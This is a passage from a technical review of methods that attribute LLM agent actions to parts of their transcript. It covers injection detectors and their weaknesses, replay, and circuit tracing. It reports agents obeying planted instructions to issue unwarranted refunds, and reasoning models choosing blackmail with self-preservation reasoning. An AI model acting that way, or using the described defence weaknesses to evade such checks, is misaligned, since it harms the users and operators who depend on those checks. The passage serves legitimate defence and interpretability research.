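| Carrying out the user's task | AgentDojo | 62.1% | 37.2% |
| Unsafe action | AgentDojo | 35.1% | 60.2% |
| Unsafe action | Agent3Sigma Stage | 31.2% | 59.7% |

When the agent carries out the user's task, the cause is often the request itself, which later steps tend to repeat. The gain probably does better there because it credits the step where information first appears. Why the order reverses for unsafe actions is less clear. The gain did worst on refusals, where it ranked the cause first in only 15 per cent of runs.

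Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, tested the gain on 1,041 questions about the actions of an agent running GPT-4.1. Outsiders can't get the necessary probabilities from that model, so they used three small open models to compute them. The gain ranked the labelled source first for 25.9, 0.1 and 6.5 per cent of the questions, depending on the model, while leave-one-out did so for 45.2, 32.5 and 34.3 per cent. Computing the gain took 36 to 45 per cent less time than leave-one-out because it uses shorter texts.

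The 0.1 per cent is one question out of 1,041, so a step other than the labelled source must have ranked first almost every time. With the same model, the gain ranked the source in the top three for 42 per cent of the questions, so a user of the method should look at several of the top steps and not rely on the first.

Liu and colleagues also question whether an action has a single main source. When an agent cancels a reservation, it chooses both a tool and a reservation number. The airline's policy and the user's confirmation may explain the choice of tool, while the number comes from the user's original request. Their benchmark therefore attaches a question to each action, such as which policy allowed it or where a value came from.

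Their own method turns the question into a contrast. It describes an alternative action that lacks the detail in question, and offers a small model the real action and the alternative as options A and B. It then calculates how sensitive the model's preference J is to each token i of the run, and gives more weight to tokens that resemble the question:

score(i) = ‖∂J/∂eᵢ‖₁ × exp(cos(eᵢ, q) / τ)

Here eᵢ is the token's embedding, q is the average embedding of the question's main words, and τ sets how much the resemblance counts. The method averages J over both orders of the options to reduce the effect of a general preference for "A".

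With the three models, the new method ranked the source first for 37.8, 57.3 and 53.5 per cent of the questions. Leave-one-out did better with the first model and worse with the other two. The comparison favors the new method, because only it received the question. The new method had particular trouble finding where a value came from. When a complete system that combined all three models got such a question wrong, it picked a later mention of the value 73 per cent of the time. In one run, a tool returned a ZIP code in step 12, but the system chose step 17, where the agent had reused it.

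### Did the user or a tool result support the call?

Some developers use attribution while an agent is running to detect indirect prompt injection, an attack in which instructions planted in a web page, email or other tool result take control of the agent.

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, look for a shift in where the support for an action comes from. They expect the user's request to be the main support in a normal run, and a tool result to be the main support after a successful attack. When the agent proposes an action that could do harm, such as sending a message or changing a file, CausalArmor calculates a leave-one-out score for the request and for each tool result:

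Δ_X = [ log p(Y | C) − log p(Y | C without X) ] / |Y|

Y is the agent's proposed output, |Y| is its length in tokens, and X is the text removed. The system flags a tool result S if

Δ_S > Δ_U − τ

where U is the user's request and τ is a margin that the developer chooses. With τ = 0, it flags any tool result that supports the action more than the request does. Raising τ flags more.

Suppose the proposed call has 20 tokens. Removing the request lowers the call's log-probability by 30, or 1.5 per token, and removing a tool result lowers it by 10, or 0.5 per token. The system doesn't flag the result at τ = 0, but it would at τ = 1.2, because 0.5 is more than 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3. Dividing by length makes no difference at τ = 0, since it scales both drops equally. Without it, other margins would be stricter for short calls than for long ones.

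As in the test on GPT-4.1, a smaller open model supplies the probabilities, here Gemma 3 12B. It can process the full transcript and all the shortened versions in one batch. If it flags a tool result, another model rewrites that result to remove instructions, and the agent chooses its action again.

CausalArmor also blanks out the reasoning the agent wrote after reading the flagged result, because that reasoning may already contain the planted goal. Without this step, the average share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.29 to 1.75 per cent. In a harder test with simulated shop customers and attackers who could read the conversation, CausalArmor reduced successful attacks on Gemini 3 Pro from 89 to 4 per cent. The agent's success on ordinary tasks fell only from 74 to 71 per cent.

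CausalArmor removes one tool result at a time, so like other leave-one-out methods, it can underestimate each result's influence when several results share it. Kim and colleagues found that it still worked well in their tests of attacks spread over several turns, but suggest future versions could score groups of results together.

### Does the call survive when outside text has less control?

Removing a tool result takes away its facts along with any instructions in it. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, try to separate the two. They define the control effect of outside text on a tool call c as

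CE(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c)

where p is the probability of the call in the real run. The second probability, p₀, comes from an imagined run in which outside text still provides information but can't steer the agent. Nobody can construct that run exactly, and closed models don't reveal the probabilities, so AttriGuard uses an approximation.

A language model first rewrites the outside text to make it less commanding. The first level of rewriting turns structured data into ordinary sentences, the second also turns direct address into reported statements, and the third weakens the text's reasons for acting. The agent then chooses its next action again, using the rewritten text instead of the original. If it chooses the same call, the call may go ahead.

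The agent rarely repeats a tool call word for word, so the test allows some differences. A call fails if the second attempt doesn't use the same tool, and passes if the tool and all the arguments match. If only the arguments differ, another model judges whether the call still fits the user's task. The result is a yes or no, so it doesn't measure how much each text contributed.

AttriGuard keeps the agent's earlier actions as recorded in the second run, because small differences in planning could otherwise add up and make a harmless call fail. This has the same drawback as holding a summary fixed. If outside text has already shaped the agent's earlier reasoning, that reasoning is still there in the second run.

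With second-level rewriting, AttriGuard stopped all the standard attacks in the main comparison on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. With first-level rewriting, 12 per cent of attacks succeeded in a test on GPT-4.1 mini. Attackers who could adapt to the defense succeeded in 7 to 10 per cent of cases, even against third-level rewriting.

A call can also not survive for reasons unrelated to outside control. On travel tasks, which needed up to 18 tool calls, Llama's success rate with no attack fell by roughly 20 per cent. He and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's instability on long runs, where it often chose different calls the second time even though the text was harmless.

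### Why influence doesn't show permission

CausalArmor assumes that the user's request is the main support for a legitimate action, but a user can authorise an action without supplying every detail. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice but doesn't include her account number, so the agent has to look it up. The tool result then strongly influences the transfer, as it should, but the user chose Alice.

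They built 24 matched cases to measure how much this matters. In one version of each case, the user's message contains a value that the action needs, and in the other a legitimate tool returns it. The permission, the action and its intended effect are the same in both versions. The cases cover sending money, sending email, and adding someone to a calendar event or a chat workspace.

The score was the user's support minus the tool result's support, so a lower score looks more like an attack. Kim and colleagues had not released the relevant code, so Ahad and colleagues reconstructed the score from the published description. Moving the value to the tool result lowered the score in all 24 cases, with both Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B as the scoring model.

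| Average change when the value moves to a tool result | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Support from the user | −0.43 | −0.53 |
| Support from the tool result | +0.75 | +0.48 |
| Score (user minus tool) | −1.18 | −1.01 |

The score measured influence correctly, because the support moved with the value. But with a margin of zero, this harmless change turned an allowed action into a flagged one in 20 cases with Llama and 18 with Gemma.

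Ahad and colleagues then compared this with a real violation, in which the agent uses the same tool but sends the money to Mallory instead of Alice. The unauthorised action looked more like an attack than the authorised action with the tool-supplied value, scoring 0.53 lower on average with Llama and 0.46 lower with Gemma. But the harmless move had shifted the average score by about twice as much. It had the larger effect in 23 of the 24 cases with Llama, but in only 14 of the 24 with Gemma.

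The reason is probably that similar sources influence the authorised and unauthorised transfers. In both, a tool result supplies the account number. They differ in whether the recipient is the person the user named, and a score that adds up influence doesn't show that. It measures how much the texts made an action more likely, which doesn't establish whether the user or operator allowed it. In the refund conversation, the customer's remark and the tool result can fully explain the 68 dollars, but the shop's rules determine whether the assistant may pay it out.

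The score still contains useful information about attacks, but no single cut-off separates authorised from unauthorised actions well. A threshold strict enough to avoid flagging any authorised action caught only 25 per cent of the unauthorised ones with Llama and 38 per cent with Gemma. In a separate check of 26 harmless decisions, the reconstructed CausalArmor activated its defence on 18. This adds work and delay, but the agent may still complete the action after the rewriting.

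AttriGuard had a different problem. When outside text conflicted with the user's request, it showed no sign of blocking unauthorised calls more often than authorised ones. It blocked 36 per cent of unauthorised calls and 47 per cent of authorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Its judge blocked 85 per cent of the unauthorised calls it reviewed, compared with 66 per cent of the authorised ones. But more than half of the unauthorised calls never reached the judge, because the second run had produced exactly the same call.

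Even so, AttriGuard reduced harm when Ahad and colleagues let agents finish their tasks. They ran 14 tasks five times each with conflicting outside text, and the unauthorised outcome occurred in 24 per cent of runs without AttriGuard and 3 per cent with it. The agent usually went on to do what the user had asked after AttriGuard blocked an unauthorised call, but never did so after it blocked an authorised one.

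A system can use an influence score to decide when to look more closely, but it still has to compare the action with the user's instruction. If the user named Alice as the recipient, a transfer to Mallory is unauthorised, no matter which text the account number came from.

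## Should the later steps be held fixed or run again?

Leave-one-out and the gain both score the action the agent took, using text from the recorded run. Neither shows what the agent would have done if an earlier step had gone differently. Finding that out requires replay, which means changing the step and letting the agent continue from there.

Rescoring and replay can give different results for the same source. In the earlier example, we changed the tool result's 15 per cent to 25. If we hold the rest of the refund conversation fixed, the probability of "68 dollars" might fall only from 0.90 to 0.88. If we instead have the assistant generate turns 4 and 6 again in each of 20 runs, it might answer 68 dollars in 1 run, compared with 18 of 20 when we rerun the unedited conversation. Rescoring estimates the direct effect, here 0.02, and replay estimates the total effect, here 0.85.

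A new run rarely contains the same words as the old one, so replay needs a test that applies to any ending, such as whether the refund is 68 dollars. The experimenter also has to decide what the customer says in the new run. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, keep the recorded user messages and regenerate only the assistant's replies, so their estimates leave out any effect that comes from changing what the user says.

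### Causal Agent Replay

*Causal Agent Replay* treats a run as a structural causal model, a set of rules that each produce one variable from the earlier ones, partly by chance. The run is

τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y]

Here s₀ is the starting state, aₖ is the agent's action at step k and oₖ is the tool's result. The model draws each action from a probability distribution that depends on all the instructions and messages so far. The developer's own rule assigns the outcome y, a score from 0 to 1.

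An intervention overrides one variable and leaves the rules for all later ones in place. The software can force a particular action, replace a tool result, edit the history or switch to a different model. The basic intervention changes nothing except the luck of the draw:

1. Keep every action before step k as recorded.
2. Have the same model choose the action at step k again.
3. Let the agent continue to the end, making each later decision anew.
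4. Repeat this K times and count how often the run ends badly.
5. Compare that share with the recorded outcome, with a confidence interval for the difference.

This comparison is flawed because redrawing an early step also redraws everything after it. Suppose a support agent reads a message with a planted instruction to refund an order, and would decide to obey it 40 per cent of the time.

| Step drawn again | Runs that end in the refund | Change from the recorded run |
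|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 40% | −60 points |
| Decide to refund it | 40% | −60 points |
| Call the refund tool | 100% | 0 |
| Write a confirmation | 100% | 0 |

The lookup seems to matter as much as the decision only because the agent makes the decision again after the lookup. *Causal Agent Replay* therefore selects the latest step whose confidence interval excludes zero, which is the decision in the table, and calls it the point of commitment.

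This rule finds the last chance to avoid the outcome, which may not be where the mistake began. If the assistant misreads 15 per cent as 50 in turn 4 and has a 30 per cent chance of rechecking the policy in turn 6, the rule selects turn 6. The step it selects also depends on the number of runs. With 20 runs per step and a simple bootstrap interval, at least four runs must avoid the bad outcome for the interval to exclude zero.

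Redrawing a step also tests only the changes that the model might produce by chance. If the assistant writes "15 per cent" in turn 4 all 20 times, redrawing turn 4 shows no effect, although changing the figure to 25 might well change the answer. *Thought Anchors* (2025), which resamples single sentences of a model's reasoning, found that resampling some kinds of sentence usually produces another sentence of the same kind. Its preferred measure counts only the new sentences that differ in meaning from the original. The model doesn't generate tool results, so to test one the experimenter has to substitute another result.

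#### Steps that cause a failure together

For failures that need two mistakes, *Causal Agent Replay* uses Shapley values. Here v(S) is the probability of a bad outcome when the steps in S keep their recorded actions and the agent redraws the others. In one synthetic test, the run ends badly only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30 per cent of the time:

v(neither kept) = 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

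v(one kept) = 0.3

v(both kept) = 1

Each step's exact Shapley value is ½ [(0.3 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.3)] = 0.455. The software estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for these two steps, and about zero for a third step that had no influence. Redrawing one step at a time would give effects of 0.91 for the earlier step and 0.70 for the later one, which add up to 1.61, well above the total effect of 0.91.

Combinations of new and recorded steps can be incoherent on real transcripts. For example, a run might generate a new lookup but keep the recorded refund call, so the agent refunds an order it never looked up.

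In the other synthetic test, which had three steps, the method correctly identified the middle one as decisive. The paper otherwise offers only a demonstration in which a support agent with simulated tools obeys a planted instruction, and the method selects the agent's decision to refund. The paper reports no accuracy on failures of real agents.

### CausalFlow

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, replace a step with a correction instead of drawing it again. They start with a failed run. For each step except the last, a language model reads the earlier steps, the step itself and feedback about the failure, then writes three slightly edited versions. The software inserts each version and works out what follows. The causal responsibility score is

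CRS(sᵢ) = 1 if at least one correction of step i leads to success, and 0 otherwise

If several corrections work, the method keeps the one closest to the original wording.

Of the four benchmarks, only MBPP, a set of Python problems, used real execution. The software ran the corrected programs against their tests. For the other three benchmarks, a language model predicted the outcome.

| Benchmark | Basis for the outcome | Failed runs | Repaired |
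|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (Python programs) | Running the tests | 488 | 41.2% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | Prediction | 330 | 52.4% |
| MedBrowseComp (medical web search) | Prediction | 335 | 44.5% |
| SealQA Hard (difficult web search) | Prediction | 146 | 21.9% |

Of the 555 repairs, 354 therefore depend on a model's judgement of what would have happened. Bonagiri and colleagues checked 30 repairs by hand on each web-search benchmark. Excluding unclear cases, they confirmed 91 per cent on SealQA Hard and 86 per cent on MedBrowseComp. This check tests how well the model judges repairs, but doesn't establish that the agent would have continued as predicted.

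The prompt for writing corrections also included the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Without the answer, the share of corrections that worked fell from 63 to 41 per cent on SealQA Hard and from 65 to 59 per cent on MedBrowseComp. The share hardly changed on GSM8K and rose on MBPP. So some of the web-search corrections may have given the agent information it had never found. A score of 1 means that a good enough replacement for the step can make the run succeed, even if the original step was reasonable.

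Finding the faulty step isn't always the best way to repair a run. On MBPP, a method that has the model criticise and rewrite its program repaired 80 per cent of failures, though it made larger edits.

### Would the run have succeeded anyway?

A rerun may succeed by luck rather than because of the correction. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 536 failed runs by groups of cooperating agents on web tasks. Complete reruns reproduced the original failure only 68 per cent of the time, even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness from the model's choice of words. When the researchers supplied the recorded results up to a chosen point and ran the agents live only after it, the figure rose to 81 per cent. Most reruns that avoided the original failure still failed in some other way. The three retry methods they tested repaired at most 6.9 per cent of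 the failures in up to three attempts, while a single correction aimed at the suspicious step repaired 20 per cent.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, subtract the luck directly. They restore a simulated online shop to its exact state before a chosen step, insert a corrected action and have the same agent continue five times. They then do the same with the agent's original action, as a placebo:

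causal repair = success rate after the correction − success rate after the original action

Placebo runs from randomly chosen steps succeeded 28 per cent of the time. This is surprisingly high, because Canale and Soulis had kept only failed runs that rarely succeeded when restarted from the agent's first irreversible action. The best of the 13 models that proposed corrections achieved a causal repair of 51 points.

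In one failed run, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation at step 43. All five continuations succeeded with a corrected email, compared with one of five with the original email, which served as the placebo. Another model proposed changing the refund at step 42 instead. None of the continuations with the changed refund succeeded, but three of five did in the placebo with the original refund. The change was therefore probably harmful, but without the placebo it would have looked as if it had no effect.

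The gap between 28 and 7 per cent suggests that the rate of lucky success varies too much between settings for one study to reuse another's figure. This rate matters most for scores that count the best of several attempts. If an unedited rerun succeeds 20 per cent of the time, at least one of three reruns will succeed 1 − 0.8³ = 49 per cent of the time. CausalFlow's results on MBPP avoid this problem because a program's tests normally give the same result each time, but the same score would be misleading for an agent that makes further random choices.

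Chance may also explain part of Li and colleagues' results. They selected 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. In each, they replaced one earlier assistant reply at a time with "Acknowledged" and regenerated the later replies. At least one replacement improved the final result in 64 per cent of the conversations, although most replacements changed nothing. Replies near the end mattered no more than earlier ones. But they tried about six replacements per conversation and compared the new results with the recorded ones, not with unedited reruns. When they repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects twice more at temperature 0, only 72 per cent stayed in the same category (better, unchanged or worse) all three times.

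A different baseline helps when an agent can hardly do the task. *Before the Fall* compares the probability of failure after a given part of the run with the probability of failure from the start. If both are 90 per cent, that part did little to cause the failure.

Even a carefully measured repair may not identify the original mistake. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Either making the agent read the policy or correcting the amount would repair the run, and both repairs count equally in their score.

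### Restoring the agent's surroundings

Rerunning a step fairly requires restoring the files, databases and other systems the agent was using, as well as the transcript. Suppose an agent has refunded 40 dollars by mistake, and we edit the refund out of its transcript. The shop's records still show the refund, so the next lookup contradicts the edited history. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that such an edit measures only the effect of what the agent sees. Measuring the total effect requires restarting from before the refund.

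Restored copies of a saved environment can behave identically to each other but differently from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tool calls fail at random, using a fixed script in place of a model. They restored each state five times, and the copies always matched each other. But the copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when 5 per cent of calls failed, and in 20 when 20 per cent did. Adding the current position in the random number sequence, which the saved states had left out, removed every difference. Comparing only the copies with each other would not have revealed the problem. Nor would comparing final results, which were always the same because the script retried failed calls until they worked.

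Exact repetition may be impossible with a hosted model. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed, none of the four calls they could compare produced the same text. Another 52 calls had no recorded counterpart because the rerun had already taken a different path. Comparing averages over many runs doesn't require exact repetition, but the restored runs must succeed and fail about as often as the original would.

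Recorded tool results can help only until the new run diverges from the original. If the new run looks up a different order, the log has no result for that call, and the software must query the real shop or a simulation. If the shop has since raised its deduction to 20 per cent, the answer may change no matter which step we edited. Luan and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee to cases where someone has reset or isolated the outside systems.

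Some actions can't be repeated safely. Rerunning a bank transfer 20 times could send the money 20 times, and nobody can unsend an email. *Causal Agent Replay* excludes real tools with such side effects. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) ranks replay above other evidence of a step's contribution, but notes that text logs alone can't restore hidden state or undo irreversible operations.

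### When the model puts back what someone removed

If we delete "15 per cent" from the summary in turn 4 and let the assistant continue, it may read the tool result again and still answer 68 dollars. The total effect of the deletion is then correctly measured as close to zero, but the recorded answer may still have depended on the summary.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, measure how hard it is to keep an idea out of a model's reasoning. They remove a sentence, generate a new continuation and check whether the sentence's content returns. If it does, they remove it again. A sentence's resilience is the number of removals needed before its content stops returning. They then measure the sentence's effect using only continuations in which its content never returned.

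They applied this to cases where four reasoning models had chosen to blackmail someone, generating 100 continuations per sentence. Sentences about self-preservation usually took no more than four attempts to eliminate and had almost no effect on the decision. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. Ordinary resampling had shown little difference between the types of sentence, apparently because the removed content returned and hid the difference. However, a continuation in which the plan never returns may have changed direction for other reasons too, so the measured difference may not come only from removing one sentence.

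Macar and colleagues also found that inserting handwritten sentences usually changed the decision less than inserting sentences the model had generated at that point. A handwritten correction that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that the step didn't matter.

### Counting the runs

For a run of 30 steps, 20 samples per step means 600 continuations. Redrawing step 1 regenerates all 30 steps, while redrawing step 30 regenerates only one, so the total is

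20 × (30 + 29 + … + 1) = 20 × 465 = 9,300 steps

This is 310 times the length of the original run. At five seconds per step, it would take about 13 hours without parallel processing. Scoring the same 30 steps with leave-one-out takes 31 passes over the recorded text and generates no new text.

Twenty samples also give a rough estimate. If half the runs end badly, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way, and halving it takes 80 samples. A placebo for each corrected action doubles the number of runs. Computing Shapley values takes far more, because each random ordering of the 30 steps adds 600 runs, so 50 orderings take 30,000.

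Replaying only a few suspicious steps takes less compute. Five steps with 20 samples each need 100 continuations, or 200 with placebos. But a shortlist based on direct effects could leave out the tool result in turn 3, which influenced the output through the summary. Recursive attribution is a better way to choose the steps because it traces the summary back to its source.

### When a fixed transcript is the better choice

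A fixed transcript is better for finding out what a particular reply drew on. To learn whether the assistant took the 15 per cent in turn 6 from the tool result or from its own summary, we have to keep both texts as they were. A rerun would replace the summary and the reply we wanted to explain with new ones. A fixed transcript is also better for explaining the airline agent's decision in turn 24, which Tang and colleagues could trace to a health reason and an insurance record without access to the airline's systems.

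Replay is better for deciding what to change. In Qian and colleagues' example of an agent that issues an unwarranted refund, scoring the recorded text can point to the agent's memory of earlier refunds. To find out whether deleting those memories would prevent such refunds, a developer has to restore the state before the decision and run the agent many times both with and without them.

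## How does circuit tracing work on a long conversation?

None of the methods so far shows how the model got from 80 dollars and 15 per cent to 68. Circuit tracing tries to do this by mapping which features were active while the model processed the text and how each influenced the next. Researchers developed it on prompts of a sentence or two, whereas conversations with tools often have thousands of tokens.

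### Replacing part of the network

Each layer of a language model has attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes information within one position. Many of an MLP's thousands of neurons respond to several unrelated things, so it is hard to tell what any one neuron contributed. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, called a transcoder, to predict the MLPs' outputs from their inputs. The transcoder uses millions of features, of which only a few are active at any position.

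If xˡ is the vector entering the MLP at layer l, the feature activations are

aˡ = JumpReLU(W_enc xˡ)

where W_enc is a learned matrix and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The predicted output of the MLP at layer l is

ŷˡ = Σₖ≤ₗ W_dec(k→l) aᵏ

The sum runs over layer l and all earlier layers k, so a feature in an early layer can write to every later layer. This makes the graphs simpler. On one analogy prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when each layer had a separate transcoder.

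Training penalises both prediction errors and active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active per token, and its normalised error was 21.7 per cent. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, would take about 210 hours on an H100 GPU. One with 5 million features for the 9B version would take about 3,844 hours. A developer does this training once per model.

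Putting the transcoder in place of the MLPs gives a replacement model. In tests on an 18-layer research model, the best one chose the same next token as the original for only half of the prompts, which excluded the easiest predictions. That isn't good enough to explain a particular answer, so the software builds a corrected version for each prompt:

1. Run the original model and record its attention weights, its MLP outputs and the numbers by which it normalises its vectors.
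2. Subtract the transcoder's predictions from the real MLP outputs, and add the differences back as constant error terms.
3. Keep the attention weights and normalising numbers at their recorded values.

The error terms guarantee that the corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original model on this prompt, so the match doesn't show that the two compute it in the same way.

### From features to a graph

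Freezing attention and normalisation makes the direct influence of one feature on another linear. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection, added up over all the routes through attention heads that touch no other feature. Suppose a feature for a percentage deduction has an activation of 5 at "15" in turn 3. A single attention head places a weight of 0.6 on that position, and the target feature responds to what the head carries with a strength of 0.5. The edge is then 5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.5.

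A feature's input is the sum of its incoming edges. If the target also receives 2.0 from a feature for the price, −0.5 from one for full refunds and 0.4 from error terms, its input is 3.4. The software computes all the edges into one target with a single backward pass that treats the frozen parts as constants, then repeats this for the other features.

The finished graph has nodes for input tokens, active features, error terms and possible next tokens. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a library for making such graphs. People can also use the library through Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' features.

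Graphs can show intermediate steps that don't appear in the text. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one path estimated the size of the sum, another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98, which is close to the right sum but has the wrong last digit. A graph for "68 dollars" might also show separate paths for the approximate size and the last digit, which a score for a sentence or turn couldn't reveal.

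The graph does not explain why the assistant wrote its earlier replies. A path that reaches the token "15" in the summary ends there, although other paths may lead back to turn 3 through the model's vectors at the positions of turn 4. Finding out why the assistant wrote "15" requires a second graph with that token as the target, so circuit tracing needs the same recursion as other flat methods.

Error nodes can also end a path early, because they have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. If the transcoder fails to represent what the model took from turn 3 while reading turn 4, the graph shows an unexplained influence starting at turn 4.

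In one of Ameisen and colleagues' example graphs, 61 per cent of the influence on the output came from input tokens and 39 per cent from error nodes. One could add up the token shares for each turn or retrieved document to get a context attribution, but the error share would have no known source. Error nodes are a much bigger problem for some prompts. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the request were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to it. Tool results full of codes and identifiers might also produce many error nodes if the transcoder saw little such text in training.

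The graph also leaves out inactive features, even if their inactivity mattered. Ameisen and colleagues found that features for known people suppress features that represent "can't answer". To explain why the model answers at all, we need to know what kept those "can't answer" features off. Similarly, if an agent should have checked a policy and didn't, we need to know what kept the relevant features off. One way to find those features is to compare the run with a similar one in which the agent does check.

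### Pruning the graph

Even short prompts can produce millions of edges, so the software keeps only the parts of the graph with the most influence on the output. To measure influence, it replaces each edge's weight with its absolute value and scales the weights of the edges into each node to add up to 1. It then adds up the influence along every route, using the same matrix sum that CAGE uses for sentences.

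The software ranks nodes by their total influence on the output and keeps the highest-ranked nodes that together account for 80 per cent of it. If six features have shares of 40, 25, 15, 10, 5 and 5 per cent, it keeps the first three. The software then recalculates the influence in the smaller graph and keeps the edges that carry about 98 per cent of it.

Pruning with these settings typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. The table shows how different cut-offs affect a graph for a made-up acronym. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes that remain in the graph, not from errors or pruned nodes.

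| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The 55 nodes are few enough for a person to study, but they come from a prompt of a few words. A long tool result may influence an answer through hundreds of features, each with a tiny share. Pruning ranks the features individually, so it could discard all of them even if together they accounted for a fifth of the influence. Adding up the shares for each turn before pruning would avoid this.

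Because the scores use absolute values, a feature that promotes "68" by one route and suppresses it equally by another gets a high score and stays in the graph, even though it has no net effect on the answer.

### What frozen attention hides

The edge calculation above used the recorded attention weight of 0.6 without explaining it. The graph can therefore show that information about a deduction moved from turn 3 to the answer, but not why the model attended to the 15 per cent clause instead of the 30-day limit next to it.

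Ameisen and colleagues describe a story that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally", and the graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show that the model selected that word because it followed "Aunt" earlier in the story. They found many cases where this omission made their graphs "essentially useless". In one, the model answers a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year.

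A graph of a conversation can therefore miss a source altogether. The customer's remark in turn 5 that the box is open may affect the answer mainly by directing the model's attention to the 15 per cent clause. If so, the remark could have almost no weight in the graph, even though removing it would change the answer. In a graph for the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had very little influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this word, too, mattered mainly through its effect on attention.

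This error probably affects instructions and questions most, because much of what they do is determine which other text is relevant. A graph would be more reliable for the price and the percentage, whose content the model has to use in its answer.

### Explaining where the model attended

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of this gap at Anthropic. They start from the relevance score that a head gives to an earlier position k when the model is at position q, before the head converts its scores to weights:

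score(q, k) = x_qᵀ W x_k

where x_q and x_k are the model's vectors at the two positions and W is a fixed matrix for that head. If each vector is a sum of features plus a bias and an error, multiplying out gives one term for every pair of features, and the terms add up exactly to the score.

Suppose an attention head gives the 15 per cent clause a score of 5.0 when the model is about to write "68". Pairs of features contribute 4.2 of this, as in the table, and terms involving biases and errors contribute the other 0.8.

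| Feature at the current position | With "a percentage" in the clause | With "open box" in the clause |
|---|---|---|
| An amount comes next | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| The customer opened the box | 0.2 | 2.4 |

In the bottom row, the customer's remark adds 2.6 to the clause's score. If the only other candidate is the 30-day limit, with a score of 3.0, the clause gets e⁵ / (e⁵ + e³), or 88 per cent of the attention. Without the bottom row, the clause's score drops to 2.4 and its share to 35 per cent. A graph with frozen attention would include the 88 per cent but attribute none of it to the remark.

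The method explains the scores but not the final weights, which also depend on the scores of competing positions. If the summary repeats the clause and also scores 5.0, the original clause's share falls to 47 per cent, though nothing in the table has changed. Kamath and colleagues can list the terms for every competing position, but someone still has to look through them to find the ones that mattered.

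#### Which heads carried the information

Explaining a head's attention is useful only if that head contributed to the answer, so Kamath and colleagues also calculate each head's share of every edge. This is hard in the original graphs, because information can pass through a different head at each layer between two features. If each layer has 32 heads and information can also skip a layer's heads, there are 33³, or nearly 36,000, possible routes across three layers.

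To avoid this, they train a sparse autoencoder on every layer, which represents the model's vector at that point as a sum of features. Each edge then crosses only one layer, and a head's contribution to it is

aₛ aₜ (vₜᵀ O V vₛ) × α

Here aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the source and target features, vₛ and vₜ are their directions, V and O are the matrices the head uses to read and write, and α is the attention weight. The disadvantage is that effects through the MLPs are no longer linear, so those edges may be harder to interpret or may apply only to the exact prompt.

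#### What the method found

In the Aunt Sally example, the relevant heads responded to features for names in general and for names of aunts or uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-or-uncle features at "Sally" for these heads only, the model began to predict other typical aunts' names. They had to suppress the features for 3 to 10 per cent of all heads, and they suspect this is because other heads started attending to the name when the first ones stopped. Freezing the attention of the remaining heads cut the number needed by more than half.

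For the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to "correct answer" features on the text of the right option. This explains why the model chose B, but not how it recognised 1945 as correct. Error nodes obscured the information from the question.

Another case is closer to checking a reply against a tool result. When asked whether a banana is yellow, Claude 3.5 Haiku used one set of attention heads that respond when two things match and another that responds when they don't. Replacing the feature for "yellow" with the one for "red" in the input to these heads changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads helped check whether 18 + 5 = 23. An assistant might use similar heads to decide whether its summary agrees with the policy, though nobody has shown this in a conversation.

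These prompts were all very short. The Aunt Sally prompt has 12 words, and the multiple-choice question fits on a few lines. With 100 active features at each position, a single pair of positions has 10,000 pairs of features. The last token of a 2,100-token conversation can attend to every earlier position, which gives about 21 million pairs of features for one head.

Kamath and colleagues also left out the effect of position, which many models build into their attention scores. They point out that if a story mentions several people with titles, the model should attend to the most recent one. In a conversation where an order number or a percentage appears five times, position could determine which copy the model attends to.

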